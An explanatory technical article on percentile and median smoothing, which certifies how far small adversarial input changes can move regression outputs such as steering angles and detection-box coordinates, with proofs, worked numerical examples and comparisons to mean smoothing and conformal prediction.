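# Percentile and median smoothing for certifying regression outputs and object detection boxes

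## What it means to certify a numerical output

Percentile smoothing is a method for proving how far an attacker can move a model's numerical output by making a small change to its input. It applies to regression models, which output numbers such as a steering angle, the corner coordinates of a box around a pedestrian, or next week's electricity demand. The method makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports a percentile of the outputs, usually the median. Two other percentiles of the same outputs give lower and upper bounds on the reported number for any input change up to a chosen size. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Detection as Regression* to protect object detectors, which find and outline objects in photographs. They adapted it from randomized smoothing, an older technique for classifiers.

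The method treats the original model, called the base model f, as a black box. The smoothed model is the one deployed, and it outputs a summary of what f returns on noisy copies of the input.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, that someone has chosen to make a model go wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, but regression models have the same weakness. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking driving models, gives an example of each. A slight perturbation changes a classifier's answer from Labrador retriever to Saluki, and an imperceptible change to a road image moves a regression model's predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

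An attack on the dog picture succeeds if the label changes, but for the steering angle somebody has to decide how many degrees of error are too many. That choice can change an attack's measured success rate from 100% to zero. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that predict pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger from 102 input numbers. On one of the networks, changing a single input within its physically plausible range pushed the relative error past 10% in all of the test cases, past 20% in about half, past 30% in 17%, and past 40% in none.

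This is why a certificate for regression takes the form of an interval. For a classifier it is enough to prove that the label stays the same. A numerical output nearly always shifts a little when the input does, so a proof of "no change" is out of reach for any model that responds to its input at all. What one can prove is a lower limit L and an upper limit U such that

L ≤ (smoothed output at x + δ) ≤ U for every perturbation δ within the budget.

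The model's user then judges whether the interval is narrow enough for the job. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) instead fixes the largest tolerable output shift and looks for the largest input change that cannot cause a larger one.

The budget, ε, limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of input coordinates. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a budget of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel of an image by 255 brightness levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, the same budget allows a change of less than one level in each.

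The guarantee covers any attack within that budget and none outside it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual setting, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and every parameter, but not the random noise, which the defender draws afresh for each query. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover geometric attacks such as rotating or shifting the picture. A slight tilt changes many pixels at once, so its ℓ2 length can be large even though a person would hardly call it a change.

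### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

By 2019 researchers had published many defences against adversarial perturbations, but stronger attacks had broken most of them. Some defences came with proofs, but these required analysing the network's internals, which was impractical for networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Randomized smoothing avoided this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Two groups had already proved guarantees for it, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the exact guarantee.

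Their smoothed classifier works by vote. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to choose under that noise. Suppose f picks the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer is the same everywhere within the ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

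Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the corresponding z. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f. The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that fits the observed probabilities but loses votes fastest as the input moves. This classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack, which makes the loss of votes easy to calculate. Because f could be this classifier, p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

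How well noise protects against an attack depends on the attack's length relative to σ. At σ = 0.25 on a 224 × 224 colour image, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 97, while certified radii are around half a unit. But that length is spread over 150,528 directions, and only the noise along the line of the attack, typically about 0.25, helps to hide it. For an attack of length 0.125, half of σ, the distribution of noisy copies around the attacked image shares about 80% of its probability with the distribution around the clean one, so a vote over one cannot differ much from a vote over the other. For an attack of length 0.5, twice σ, the two share only about 32%, and a certificate at that distance with two classes requires the winner to have about 98% of the vote.

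On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, which means that for 49% of the test images the smoothed classifier gave the right label and provably kept it under any perturbation shorter than 0.5. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, raised the figure to 56% within the year by training the base classifier on attacks aimed at its smoothed version. Later work put a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise, in front of the base classifier f. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, the technology behind image generators, give state-of-the-art results in that role. Certification now takes less computation, but computation is still the method's main burden. Zargarbashi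 and colleagues treat about 2,000 model runs per input as normal.

### The fact that carries over to regression

Behind the classification theorem lies a more general statement about averages. Take any function f with values between 0 and 1, and let q(x) be its average when Gaussian noise of level σ perturbs the input x. Then the quantity σΦ⁻¹(q(x)) changes by at most the length of the input change:

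|σΦ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) − σΦ⁻¹(q(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

Mathematicians call a function with this property 1-Lipschitz. Salman and colleagues proved the statement for σ = 1 and noted how other noise levels enter, and Chiang and colleagues restated it with σ written out. Solving for q gives a form that is easier to read. Under any perturbation within the budget ε,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q(x)) − ε/σ) ≤ q(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q(x)) + ε/σ).

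If the budget ε equals the noise level σ, an average of 0.50 at the clean input can move anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84, and an average of 0.90 can move anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99. For a given average, these limits depend only on the ratio ε/σ, so doubling both the budget and the noise leaves them unchanged.

The function f need not be continuous. For example, it can equal 1 when the base classifier chooses class A and 0 otherwise. Then q is the probability that the classifier chooses class A, and that probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(q), which is the two-class version of the theorem above. For regression, it is useful to let f equal 1 when the base model returns a number no greater than y and 0 otherwise.

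### Distribution functions, percentiles and medians

Suppose a steering model runs on ten noisy copies of one road image and returns these angles, sorted from smallest to largest:

1.7°, 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1°, 2.2°, 2.3°, 2.4°, 2.6°, 14.0°

The distribution function F of the list gives, for any number v, the fraction of entries at or below v. Four of the ten angles are at most 2.0°, so F(2.0°) = 0.4. A percentile does the reverse, giving a value for a chosen fraction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines the p-th percentile as the smallest value v for which F(v) is at least p. In a list of n numbers, this is the k-th smallest, where k is p times n, rounded up. The 16th percentile of the ten angles is the second smallest, 1.8°, and the 84th is the ninth smallest, 2.6°.

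The median is the 50th percentile, here the fifth angle, 2.1°. The definition above always gives a number the model returned, whereas school textbooks often average the two middle values, which would give 2.15°. The average of the whole list is 3.3°, higher than nine of the ten entries, because of the single 14.0°. This sensitivity to extreme values makes averages awkward for regression.

The same definitions apply to a model under noise, with probabilities in place of fractions. F(y) is the probability that the base model returns y or less on a noisy copy of the input. This probability is the average of a yes-or-no function, so the limits on q apply to it directly and give the percentile bound. When the budget equals the noise level, the median at any attacked input lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles at the clean input. Estimated from the ten angles, this interval would be 1.8° to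 2.6°, although ten runs are far too few to establish those percentiles with any confidence.

### Stability, accuracy and coverage

A smoothing certificate guarantees that the smoothed output stays near its clean value under attack, not that the output is accurate. A model that predicts a steering angle of 5° for every road image has a certified interval of zero width but is useless for driving. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* that smoothing moves towards this extreme as the noise level σ grows, with tighter bounds around less informative predictions.

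A certificate also cannot show whether an input has already been attacked. Cullen and colleagues stress that an attacked input can receive a certificate just as a clean one can, and they worry that the word "guaranteed" gives users a false sense of security. The warning is fair, but the certificate is still useful when the input has been attacked. Distance is symmetric, so if the input lies within ε of some clean original, the interval computed from it must contain the smoothed output for that original. The operator has to assume that the input is that close.

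Accuracy is how close the output is to the true value, so guaranteeing it under attack requires knowing that value as well as the certificate. If the certified interval runs from 1.8° to 2.6° and the correct angle is 2.5°, no attack within the budget can cause an error above 0.7°. Similarly, for object detection, Chiang and colleagues count a box as certifiably correct when even the worst box consistent with the certified coordinates overlaps the true box by more than a set threshold. This check works on a test set where people have drawn the true boxes, but in deployment those boxes are not available, and the certificate guarantees only that the output is stable.

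A different technique, conformal prediction, guarantees coverage, meaning that an interval contains the true value with a stated frequency. In its simplest form, one sets aside labelled examples that the model has not trained on, measures the model's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error is the margin added on either side of every future prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time even if the model is poor, though a poor model makes them wide. The 90% is an average over many inputs and over the choice of set-aside examples, so the frequency may be lower for a particular kind of input.

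The argument holds only if the new input is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. An attacker who tampers with the new input breaks that condition. *ConfGuard* (2026), a design for monitoring AI agents that handle machine maintenance, therefore claims no coverage guarantee for its conformal intervals under attack. In measurements reported in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage on attacked inputs, while versions that build in smoothing bounds keep it. The two techniques can thus work together, but Bahari and colleagues distinguish conformal prediction, which aims to cover the ground truth, from smoothing, which aims to confine the output.

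Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for each input or only on average. A smoothing certificate holds for the individual input, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced the certificate for ImageNet classifiers with a faster stand-in, calibrated so that on average at most 5% of future inputs would be approved even though an attack had flipped their label. This cut the certification step from 1,950 model runs to one, but the share of images with a certificate at radius 0.14 fell from 70% to 56%. That trade-off could suit a system that handles millions of harmless inputs, but it is less suitable where an attacker can choose which input to target.

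### Which model the guarantee covers

All of these smoothing guarantees apply only to the smoothed model. Certification doesn't make the base model any less fragile, so a steering network that jumps from 0.1° to 21° on a doctored image will still do so. Anyone who certifies the smoothed model but deploys the base model on single frames to save time has no protection. Zhang and Frank criticise some earlier regression certificates for a related mismatch. Those certificates confine the smoothed output to a region around the base model's prediction, even though the smoothed output is the one used.

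The smoothed model runs f many times for every prediction, and it is usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs because f now receives them with noise added. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

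## Why averaging needs bounded outputs

The most obvious way to smooth a regression model is mean smoothing, which reports the average of the outputs on the noisy copies. The limits on q given earlier could certify this average, but they apply only to functions with values between 0 and 1. Using them on a steering angle or a pixel coordinate requires knowing the lowest possible output l and the highest possible output u.

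### The bound from the range

Suppose the base model f always returns a value in [l, u], and write g(x) for its average under noise. The rescaled function (f − l)/(u − l) lies between 0 and 1, and its average is q(x) = (g(x) − l)/(u − l). Putting this q into the earlier limits, multiplying by u − l and adding l gives a bound in the original units. Chiang and colleagues write it with the shorthand η(x) = σΦ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)):

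l + (u − l) · Φ((η(x) − ‖δ‖₂)/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ((η(x) + ‖δ‖₂)/σ).

To cover every perturbation within the budget, replace ‖δ‖₂ by ε.

The left edge of a box in an image 416 pixels wide has l = 0 and u = 416. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 in their experiments, so ε/σ = 1.44. If the detector puts the edge at exactly pixel 208 in every noisy run, then q = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) = 0, and the limits on the rescaled average are Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and Φ(1.44) = 0.925. The certified interval then runs from about pixel 31 to pixel 385, which is 85% of the image's width, even though the detector's output never varied.

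The interval is this wide because the bound uses only the average and the range. An average of 208 could also come from a model that returns 0 on one side of a flat boundary through the input space and 416 on the other, with half of the noisy copies on each side. Salman and colleagues prove that a step function like this is the worst case, as it is for classifiers. An attack of length 1.44σ straight across the boundary raises the share of 416s from 50% to 92.5% and the average to 385. A single run that returns 208 would rule out this model, but the bound doesn't use individual runs. Certifying the edge to within 5 pixels by this method would require cutting the budget from 0.36 to about 0.0075.

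If the edge is at pixel 20 instead, and every run again agrees, the rescaled average is 20/416 = 0.048, and Φ⁻¹(0.048) is about −1.66. Subtracting and adding 1.44 gives −3.10 and −0.22, which correspond to probabilities of 0.001 and 0.41. The certified interval now runs from about 0 to 171, less than half as wide as before, although the detector was just as consistent.

### Three complaints about mean smoothing

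Chiang and colleagues call this effect location dependence. The bound is loosest when the average lies midway between l and u and tightens towards either end, so a pedestrian in the centre of the frame gets a weaker certificate than the same pedestrian near the edge. They give the loosest point as (u − l)/2, which is the midpoint only when l = 0. They add that location dependence makes the system more vulnerable to attacks on the middle of the output range, which I think goes too far.

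 A loose bound limits what one can prove about the detector, but it does not make the detector any easier to fool.

Their second complaint, skewness, has two parts. First, the certificate ignores how concentrated the outputs are, so a detector that returns 208 every time gets the same interval as one that returns 0 half the time and 416 the other half. Second, a few extreme outputs can shift the average, as the single 14.0° did among the ten steering angles.

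The third objection to averaging is that it blurs the base model's outputs. When a model returns only certain discrete values, the average can fall between them. Suppose a detector numbers its classes 1 for person, 2 for bicycle and 3 for car. If half of the noisy runs return "person" and half return "car", the average is 2, or "bicycle". Averaging can also distort continuous outputs. In a one-dimensional illustration with noise level 0.5, Chiang and colleagues show that the average is too high at one input and too low at another, because averaging pulls both towards a common value. The median stays closer to the original function.

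A better bound could remove the location dependence and account for concentration, but the pull of extreme values and the blurring would remain because averaging itself causes them.

### Clipping

The range-based bound is still used for outputs with a natural range, such as a probability or a coordinate inside an image. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), for example, restates it for detecting anomalies in time series. Many other outputs, such as prices, distances or electricity demand, have no obvious upper limit. If the range from l to u is infinite, the bound is infinitely wide and certifies nothing.

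The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any output below a limit l with l and any output above a limit u with u, where both limits are chosen in advance. The range-based bound then applies because all clipped outputs lie in [l, u]. For pedestrian paths, Bahari and colleagues take the two limits from the model's predictions on its training data.

Clipping, however, changes the base model to min(u, max(l, f(x))), and the certificate covers only the average of the clipped outputs. Suppose that 99 of 100 noisy runs return 10 and one returns 10,000. The plain average is 109.9. Clipping each output to the range from 0 to 100 lowers the average to 10.9, and only this second average has a certificate. An operator who certifies with clipping therefore has to clip each output before averaging in deployment too. Clipping the finished average instead would give 100, which the certificate does not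 cover. The limits must also be the same for every input, since an attacker could otherwise shift the range along with the outputs.

A narrow range distorts legitimate predictions that fall outside it, but widening the range loosens the bound in direct proportion. For an average at the centre of the range and ε/σ = 1.44, the certified interval always covers 85% of the range, which is 850 units for a range of 1,000 and 8,500 units for a range of 10,000. Computer outputs are always bounded, because a standard 32-bit number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but an interval covering 85% of that range is too wide to be useful.

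### A bound from the whole distribution

Chiang and colleagues say that percentile smoothing gives a useful certificate for unbounded outputs "where mean smoothing fails". Their example is a base model whose outputs under noise follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The range-based bound is then infinitely wide, while the median can move by at most ε/σ. But this example shows only that the range-based bound fails. A bound that uses the whole distribution of outputs, and not just their average, can do much better.

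Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) developed such a bound for classifier confidence scores in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They motivate it with a classifier that returns a score of 0.55 for every noisy copy of an input. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so the classifier must also return 0.55 with probability 1 around every other input, and no attack can change its average score. The range-based bound, however, guarantees an average above 0.5 only up to a distance of 0.126σ.

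The idea is to break the average into yes-or-no questions. If the outputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards, their average equals the probability of getting at least 1, plus the probability of getting at least 2, and so on. The earlier limits apply to each of these probabilities without any rescaling. Raising every probability to its upper limit and adding them up gives an upper limit on the attacked average. For continuous outputs the sum becomes an integral. If the outputs are never negative and G stands for the Gaussian noise, then

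g(x + δ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P[f(x + G) ≥ t]) + ε/σ) dt.

A matching formula gives the lower limit, and negative outputs need a mirror-image term.

The integral is easy to compute when the outputs are normally distributed. If they have mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of an output of at least t is Φ((μ − t)/s). Adding ε/σ inside Φ gives Φ((μ + sε/σ − t)/s), the probability for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by sε/σ. The average can therefore move by at most sε/σ in either direction. A linear model reaches this limit when the attack points in its steepest direction. In the example from Chiang and colleagues, s is 1, so the average can move by at most ε/σ. This equals their limit for the median, so the example does not show a difference between the two methods.

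Suppose the outputs for the box edge at pixel 208 are approximately normal with a spread of 5 pixels. The interval based on this distribution is 208 ± 7.2 pixels, compared with 208 ± 177 pixels from the range alone.

The integral is finite only if large outputs become rare quickly enough, because an attack can multiply small probabilities by large factors. At ε/σ = 1.44, an attack could raise the frequency of an output from 1% of noisy runs to as much as 19%. An output that occurs once in 10,000 runs could become up to 113 times as frequent, reaching 1.1%, and one that occurs once in a million runs could become up to 461 times as frequent. A finite average at the clean input therefore does not quite guarantee a finite limit under attack, but a bound from Zhang and Frank shows that a finite variance does.

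### Estimating an average from samples

So far the distribution of outputs has been treated as known, but in practice it must be estimated from a finite number of noisy runs. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 per image. With 99.9% confidence, a standard inequality then bounds the probability of exceeding each threshold to within 0.62 percentage points of the observed frequency, for all thresholds simultaneously. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the resulting certificates were significantly stronger than the range-based ones.

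Their method still assumes that the scores lie between known limits a and b, because the runs may miss rare high scores. Up to 0.62% of the probability could lie above the largest observed value, and at ε/σ = 1.44 an attack could raise that share to 14%. Those outputs could be as large as b, so every additional unit of b raises the upper limit on the average by 0.14 units. Counting only the runs above one threshold fixed in advance gives a sharper estimate. If none of the 100,000 runs exceeds that threshold, at most 0.007% of the probability lies above it, but an attack could raise that share to 0.9%, so the upper limit on the average still grows without bound as b increases.

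For the box edge with a spread of 5 pixels, 100,000 runs and outputs confined to the image, this method gives an interval of roughly 173 to 243, which is far narrower than 31 to 385. But only 7 of the 35 pixels on each side come from the attack. The other 28 come from estimating the distribution, and nearly all of that comes from the tails.

A better estimator cannot fully remove this difficulty, as Barber (2020) argues in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* Suppose two models behave identically, except that the second returns a billion once in a million runs. With 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance of never seeing that output, and then the samples give no way to distinguish the models. Yet the rare output adds 1,000 to the second model's average, and a larger one would add more. An interval that is valid for both models has to allow for both averages, and because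 the rare output can be arbitrarily large, no finite interval is wide enough for every case.

The result goes back to a theorem by Bahadur and Savage (1956). According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), the theorem makes it impossible to estimate a mean without a known bound on some moment, such as the variance. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the assumptions that existing methods use to get around this, including a known range, a known bound on the variance and a condition on how fast the tails decay, none of which a black-box model guarantees.

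Clipping does supply one. As *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out, a known finite interval for the outputs is enough to escape the theorem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded variables, then puts the true average within

(u − l) · √(ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2n))

of the average of n runs, with confidence c. With a range of 416 pixels, 2,000 runs and a confidence of 99.999%, the margin is 23 pixels. Including it widens the range-based interval for the edge at pixel 208 from 31–385 to about 24–392. A wide range thus costs twice, once in the bound on the attack and once in the estimate of the average.

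Recent work still has this problem. Zhang and Frank certify unbounded outputs using the variance, which they estimate from samples, assuming that the estimate is approximately normally distributed. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee strict validity for a finite sample, though they found the approximation highly accurate from about 10,000 runs upwards for the models they tested. It cannot hold for every black box, because an output that appears once in a million runs can account for almost all of the variance and still be missing from the sample.

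## The percentile bound and its proof

A percentile, unlike an average, depends only on the share of outputs at or below each value, and the limits on q restrict how much an attack can change that share. Percentile smoothing therefore does not require a known range, a variance or clipping.

### Two forms of a percentile

Write F_x(y) = P[f(x + G) ≤ y] for the distribution function of the outputs at x, where G is the Gaussian noise. The percentile-smoothed model reports the p-th percentile:

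Q_x(p) = inf{y : F_x(y) ≥ p}.

Here inf means infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set. The LibreTexts page *The Quantile Function* defines quantiles the same way for every probability distribution, continuous or not.

Discrete outputs can leave a percentile ambiguous. Take again the detector that numbers its classes, and suppose that half of the noisy runs return 1 (person) and half return 3 (car). F_x is then 0.5 from 1 up to 3, where it jumps to 1. The definition above gives a median of 1, but 3 has an equal claim, since half of the outputs lie below it and none above. A second form of the percentile picks that value:

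Q⁺_x(p) = sup{y : F_x(y) ≤ p},

where sup is short for supremum, the upper edge of a set. The lower form Q and the upper form Q⁺ differ only if F_x is flat at exactly height p, and then they are the two ends of the flat stretch. Since software may break such a tie either way, a guarantee for discrete outputs has to hold for both forms. Chiang and colleagues define both for this reason. They write Q with a line above it and Q⁺ with a line below, which is easy to misread, because the underlined form is never the smaller of the two.

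### The theorem

For a noise level σ and a perturbation budget ε, the shifted percentiles are

p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

Q_x(p₋) ≤ Q_{x+δ}(p) ≤ Q_x(p₊).

The middle term is the smoothed output at the attacked input. The lower and upper bounds come from noisy copies of x alone, so computing them doesn't require a search for attacks. The base model can be random, as Cohen and colleagues note for their classification theorem.

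The same statement holds with Q⁺ in place of Q throughout. Chiang and colleagues use the narrowest combination, the interval from Q⁺_x(p₋) to Q_x(p₊). This interval contains both forms of the smoothed output, but only for attacks strictly shorter than ε. For an attack of length exactly ε, a tie can put the smoothed output just outside the interval.

### The proof

Fix a number y, and consider the function that equals 1 wherever the base model returns y or less and 0 everywhere else. Its average under noise is F_x(y) at the clean input and F_{x+δ}(y) at the attacked one. The limits on q apply to any function with values between 0 and 1, so

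Φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(y)) − ε/σ) ≤ F_{x+δ}(y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(y)) + ε/σ).

For the upper end, set y to U = Q_x(p₊). By the definition of a percentile, F_x(U) is at least p₊. The left-hand inequality then gives

F_{x+δ}(U) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ε/σ) = p,

because subtracting ε/σ undoes the shift that produced p₊. At the attacked input, then, at least a share p of the outputs lies at or below U. The p-th percentile there is the smallest value with that property, so it cannot exceed U.

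For the lower end, if y is below L = Q_x(p₋), then F_x(y) < p₋, because L is the smallest value at which F_x reaches p₋. The right-hand inequality then gives F_{x+δ}(y) < p. This holds for every y below L, so the percentile at the attacked input is at least L.

Chiang and colleagues write F_x(U) = p₊ in their proof, where this one has F_x(U) ≥ p₊. Equality is correct for continuous outputs, but with discrete outputs F_x can jump past p₊ without equalling it. The proof needs only the inequality, so the theorem still holds. Slips of this kind are common enough that *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses* (2023) sets out to correct several, and it works through what does and does not hold where a distribution function jumps or is flat.

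The only difficult step in proving the limits on q is the Lipschitz fact, and Salman and colleagues give a short proof of it. Take σ = 1 and move the input in a direction u of length 1. The average q then changes at the rate E[f(x + G) · (G·u)], which weights each value of f by the component of the noise along u. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and the same average q, the one with the fastest change equals 1 where that component is largest and 0 elsewhere. Any other function could raise the rate by moving some of its weight to places with a larger component. The fastest possible rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(q)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This is also the slope of Φ at the point Φ⁻¹(q), so Φ⁻¹(q) changes no faster than the input moves.

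### How wide the interval is

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the ratio ε/σ is 1.44. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, so the shifted percentiles are Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%. No attack within the budget can push the median below the 7.5th percentile of the clean outputs or above the 92.5th.

Percentiles other than the median have one bound closer to a tail. At the same ratio, the bounds on the 90th percentile are the 43.7th and 99.7th percentiles, so the upper bound depends on the largest 0.3% of outputs. This is a good reason to report the median.

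The width of the interval between these levels, in pixels or degrees, depends on how closely the outputs agree. If the detector puts the left edge of a box at pixel 208 in every noisy run, all percentiles equal 208 and the certified interval has zero width. In the same case, the range-based bound for the average ran from 31 to 385. The edge's location no longer affects the width either, since a detector that always returns 20 also gets an interval of zero width.

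If the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, their p-th percentile is μ + sΦ⁻¹(p). Shifting Φ⁻¹(p) by ε/σ moves this value by sε/σ, so the certified interval is

Q_x(p) ± sε/σ.

For the box edge with a spread of 5 pixels, the average had the same interval, 208 ± 7.2, but only when the tails were known too.

At ε/σ = 1.44, up to 7.5% of the outputs on each side can take any value, even an infinite one, without affecting the interval. If 99% of noisy runs return 10 and 1% return 10,000, both ends of the interval are 10. Above 7.5%, stray outputs can move an end of the interval by any amount. The stray 14.0° in the first section is one of ten steering angles, or 10% of the outputs. At ε/σ = 1 the interval was 1.8° to 2.6°, but at ε/σ = 1.44 the 92.5th percentile is the tenth angle, and the interval runs from 1.7° to 14.0°.

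The bound does poorly when the outputs form two clusters. Suppose a detector hesitates between two objects and puts the edge at pixel 100 in 60% of noisy runs and at pixel 300 in the other 40%. The median is 100, the 7.5th percentile is 100 and the 92.5th is 300, so the interval spans the whole gap, even though the smoothed edge can never land inside it. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so an output value with probability zero at the clean input also has probability zero at the attacked one. An attack could therefore only switch the median from 100 to 300, and the bound rules this out only for attacks of size up to σΦ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.063.

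With a 95–5 split, the interval has zero width for budgets up to σΦ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.41. This is the two-class radius of Cohen and colleagues, with "100" and "300" as the classes. For a single coordinate, the median selects one of two competing values instead of a value halfway between them. Chiang and colleagues claim this advantage for whole boxes, but they take the median of each coordinate separately, so the four medians may come from different boxes.

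### Why the outputs alone allow no narrower interval

A better proof could not shrink the interval without more information about the base model. To see why, choose a direction u of length 1 and define a rival model

f*(z) = Q_x(Φ(u·(z − x)/σ)).

The rival function measures how far its input z lies from x along u, converts that distance to a number between 0 and 1, and returns the corresponding percentile of the original model's outputs. Its output depends only on one linear projection of z and never decreases as that projection increases.

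On noisy copies of x, u·G/σ follows the standard normal distribution, so Φ(u·G/σ) is uniform between 0 and 1. Applying a distribution's percentile function to uniform random numbers reproduces that distribution. *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses* derives this from the properties of the two percentile forms. The rival therefore has the same output distribution at x as the original model.

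Perturbing the rival's input by a length ε along u adds ε/σ to the normal variable, so the variable's p-th percentile rises from Φ⁻¹(p) to Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ. The rival's p-th percentile becomes Q_x(Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)), the upper end of the certified interval. A perturbation of the same length in the opposite direction gives the lower end. A certificate that uses only the output distribution has to cover the rival as well as the original, so it must include both ends.

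For normal outputs, the rival is a linear model. With the edge at 208 and a spread of 5 pixels, it is f*(z) = 208 + 5u·(z − x)/σ, and an attack of length 0.36 along u moves every output by 7.2 pixels. For the two clusters, it is a step from 100 to 300 across a flat boundary, like the worst-case classifier. For a distribution with several values, it is a staircase, the worst case Kumar and colleagues found for average confidence scores. The same rival is the worst case for the average and all percentiles, because an attack along u lowers F_{x+δ}(y) as far as the limits allow for every y at once.

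Real detectors are unlikely to resemble the rival. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector within the budget and reduced its recall, the share of true objects that it finds, by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose for that detector. But their attack was fairly weak, as it took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only 5 noisy samples. When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers for small photographs, their attack grew stronger as they added samples, up to about 128. The experiment on the detector is some evidence that the bound is loose, but a stronger attack might have come closer to it.

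Further measurements can rule out the rival. Recording which noise vector produced each output makes it possible to check whether the outputs rise steadily in one direction, as the rival's must. Zhang and Frank use this kind of information, the gradient of the smoothed model, to tighten certificates for averages. The percentile bound doesn't use it, so it needs only a list of outputs.

### Increasing maps and clipping

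An increasing function preserves the order of the outputs, so if T is continuous and increasing, the p-th percentile of T(f) is T applied to the p-th percentile of f. The certificate's lower and upper bounds convert the same way. If a model predicts the base-10 logarithm of a price and its certified median lies between 2.0 and 2.3, the median price lies between 100 and about 200. Averages do not convert this way. The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but the average of their logarithms is 1, which converts back to 10.

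A decreasing function reverses the order, so the p-th percentile becomes the (1 − p)-th. The median remains the median, except that its lower and upper forms may swap in a tie.

Clipping is flat outside the chosen range and increasing inside it, so it can make different values equal but can't reverse their order. The rule therefore still holds, and the median of the clipped outputs is min(u, max(l, m)), where m is the original median and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range. Clipping changes the median only if m lies outside the range. With 99 outputs of 10 and one of 10,000, clipping to the range from 0 to 100 cuts the average by about 90% but leaves the median at 10. Clipping to the range from 20 to 100 would raise the median to 20.

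Clipping each output before taking the median gives the same result as clipping only the median, which is not true of the average. When an output has natural limits, clipping can also narrow the certified interval without weakening the guarantee. For example, if the interval for the left edge of a box runs from −4 to 11, clipping coordinates to the image changes it to 0 to 11.

### The role of the noise level

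For a fixed budget, more noise brings the shifted percentiles closer together. The table shows this for the median at ε = 0.36. Its last column gives the spread of normally distributed outputs at which the certified interval is ±7.2 pixels.

| Noise level σ | ε/σ | Shifted percentiles | Spread s for ±7.2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.00 | 0.13% and 99.87% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 7.5% and 92.5% | 5 |
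| 0.50 | 0.72 | 23.6% and 76.4% | 10 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 35.9% and 64.1% | 20 |

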